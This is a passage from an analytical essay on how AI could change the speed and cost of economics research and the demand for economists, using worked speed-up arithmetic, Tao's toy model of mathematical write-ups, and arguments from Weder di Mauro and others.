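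The 400 hours might include choosing a question, getting permission to use confidential tax records, arguing about identification and answering referees. Checking the AI's output could add more hours. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saving on such checks. If checking took a quarter of the 540 hours saved here, it would add 135 hours, making the project 595 hours long and the speed-up about 1.7 times.

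In general, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − p + p/s), where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share. To match Binder's estimate of a fiftyfold speed-up for mathematics in 2026, the whole project would have to take 20 hours, and AI would have to take over at least 98% of the work, including most of the seminars and the data permissions.

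Mathematicians have met the same limit now that AI can solve problems quickly. Saunders describes a toy model by Tao in which a hard problem used to take six months to solve and another month to write up. AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing only to three weeks, so solving becomes about 180 times faster but the whole process only about ten times faster. In Tao's numbers, solutions increase from 100 to 5,000 while careful write-ups increase from 90 to 500, so the well-written share falls from 90% to 10% and good write-ups become harder to find.

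The October results largely avoided the slow steps because others had already posed the questions and OpenAI published the papers itself. An economist could save time the same way, as Furman did with his one-sentence question about the UK minimum wage. But a government would still have to find out whether the answer is right before acting on it.

The calculation assumes that AI doesn't reduce the 400 hours, but eventually it may. If AI also halved those hours, by drafting replies to referees and finding flaws before seminar participants do, the project would take 260 hours, which is almost four times faster.

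### When cheaper research needs more economists

Demand for economists can increase when studies take less time, as Mulligan reported from his two offices. At 460 hours per study instead of 1,000, the number of studies must rise about 2.2-fold to keep the same economists busy.

Whether economists end up with more or less work depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. Suppose the price of a study falls in proportion to the hours it takes. If each 1% fall in price raises the number of studies by about 0.5%, there are 47% more studies, but economists work 32% fewer hours in total. If each 1% fall raises the number by about 1.5%, there are 3.2 times as many studies and economists work 47% more hours. Total hours stay the same if each 1% fall in price brings 1% more studies.

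Demand for research is likely to respond strongly to lower prices where many people have decisions to make and could never afford the research. A small city that wouldn't pay $50,000 for a study of its bus fares might pay $23,000. Demand will respond weakly where something else is fixed, such as a president's reading time or the space in top journals. The top five economics journals publish 300 to 400 articles a year, and Weder di Mauro, in *AI, the future of economic research and of the many-handed economist*, counts 8,000 to 11,000 professors at universities that train PhDs. Ignoring coauthors, that is one article per professor every 20 to 37 years. She fears that economists will put ever more effort into competing for this space without adding much to knowledge.

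More studies would also create different jobs from the ones AI takes, mostly for senior economists rather than research assistants. Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* uses Friedrich Hayek's work on dispersed knowledge to explain why knowing which facts matter, and how a particular institution works in practice, would become more valuable if anyone could buy standard analysis cheaply. An economist who has spent years with a state's unemployment office may know that a change in its records came from a new form rather than a change in the labor market.

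This protection lasts only as long as people are better than AI at the remaining work. If AI could also choose good questions and defend an identification strategy, a study might need only ten hours of an economist's time. Demand for studies would then have to grow a hundredfold to keep all economists employed, and few markets grow that much.

Demand also depends on what customers believe they need, and they can be wrong. Weder di Mauro imagines a minister who is tired of economists' caveats and prefers a machine that gives one decisive answer, but she thinks ministers are more likely to want a human adviser. Once technical analysis is cheap, she argues, advisers whom ministers trust and who accept the blame for bad advice will be scarce. That seems plausible for senior advisers, but there would be few such jobs.

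Most established economists don't seem to expect much disruption. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network that Weder di Mauro heads, asked its fellows how AI would affect the profession, and almost 90% of respondents thought it likely that the way economists do and publish research would change little. She finds this view surprisingly benign, and notes that most of the fellows have tenure and so have little reason to expect disruption to affect them personally. She wrote this in July, before most of the year's results in mathematics.

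Governments, banks and companies pay for economists' work, whereas few people outside universities ever paid for a theorem. This gives economists an advantage over mathematicians, but it could also attract competition. According to 凤凰网's summary, the Bloomberg piece predicts that some pure mathematicians will move to applied problems, where people still have to decide how to pose the question. If many of them choose economics, more people could be looking for work there even if AI replaces nobody.
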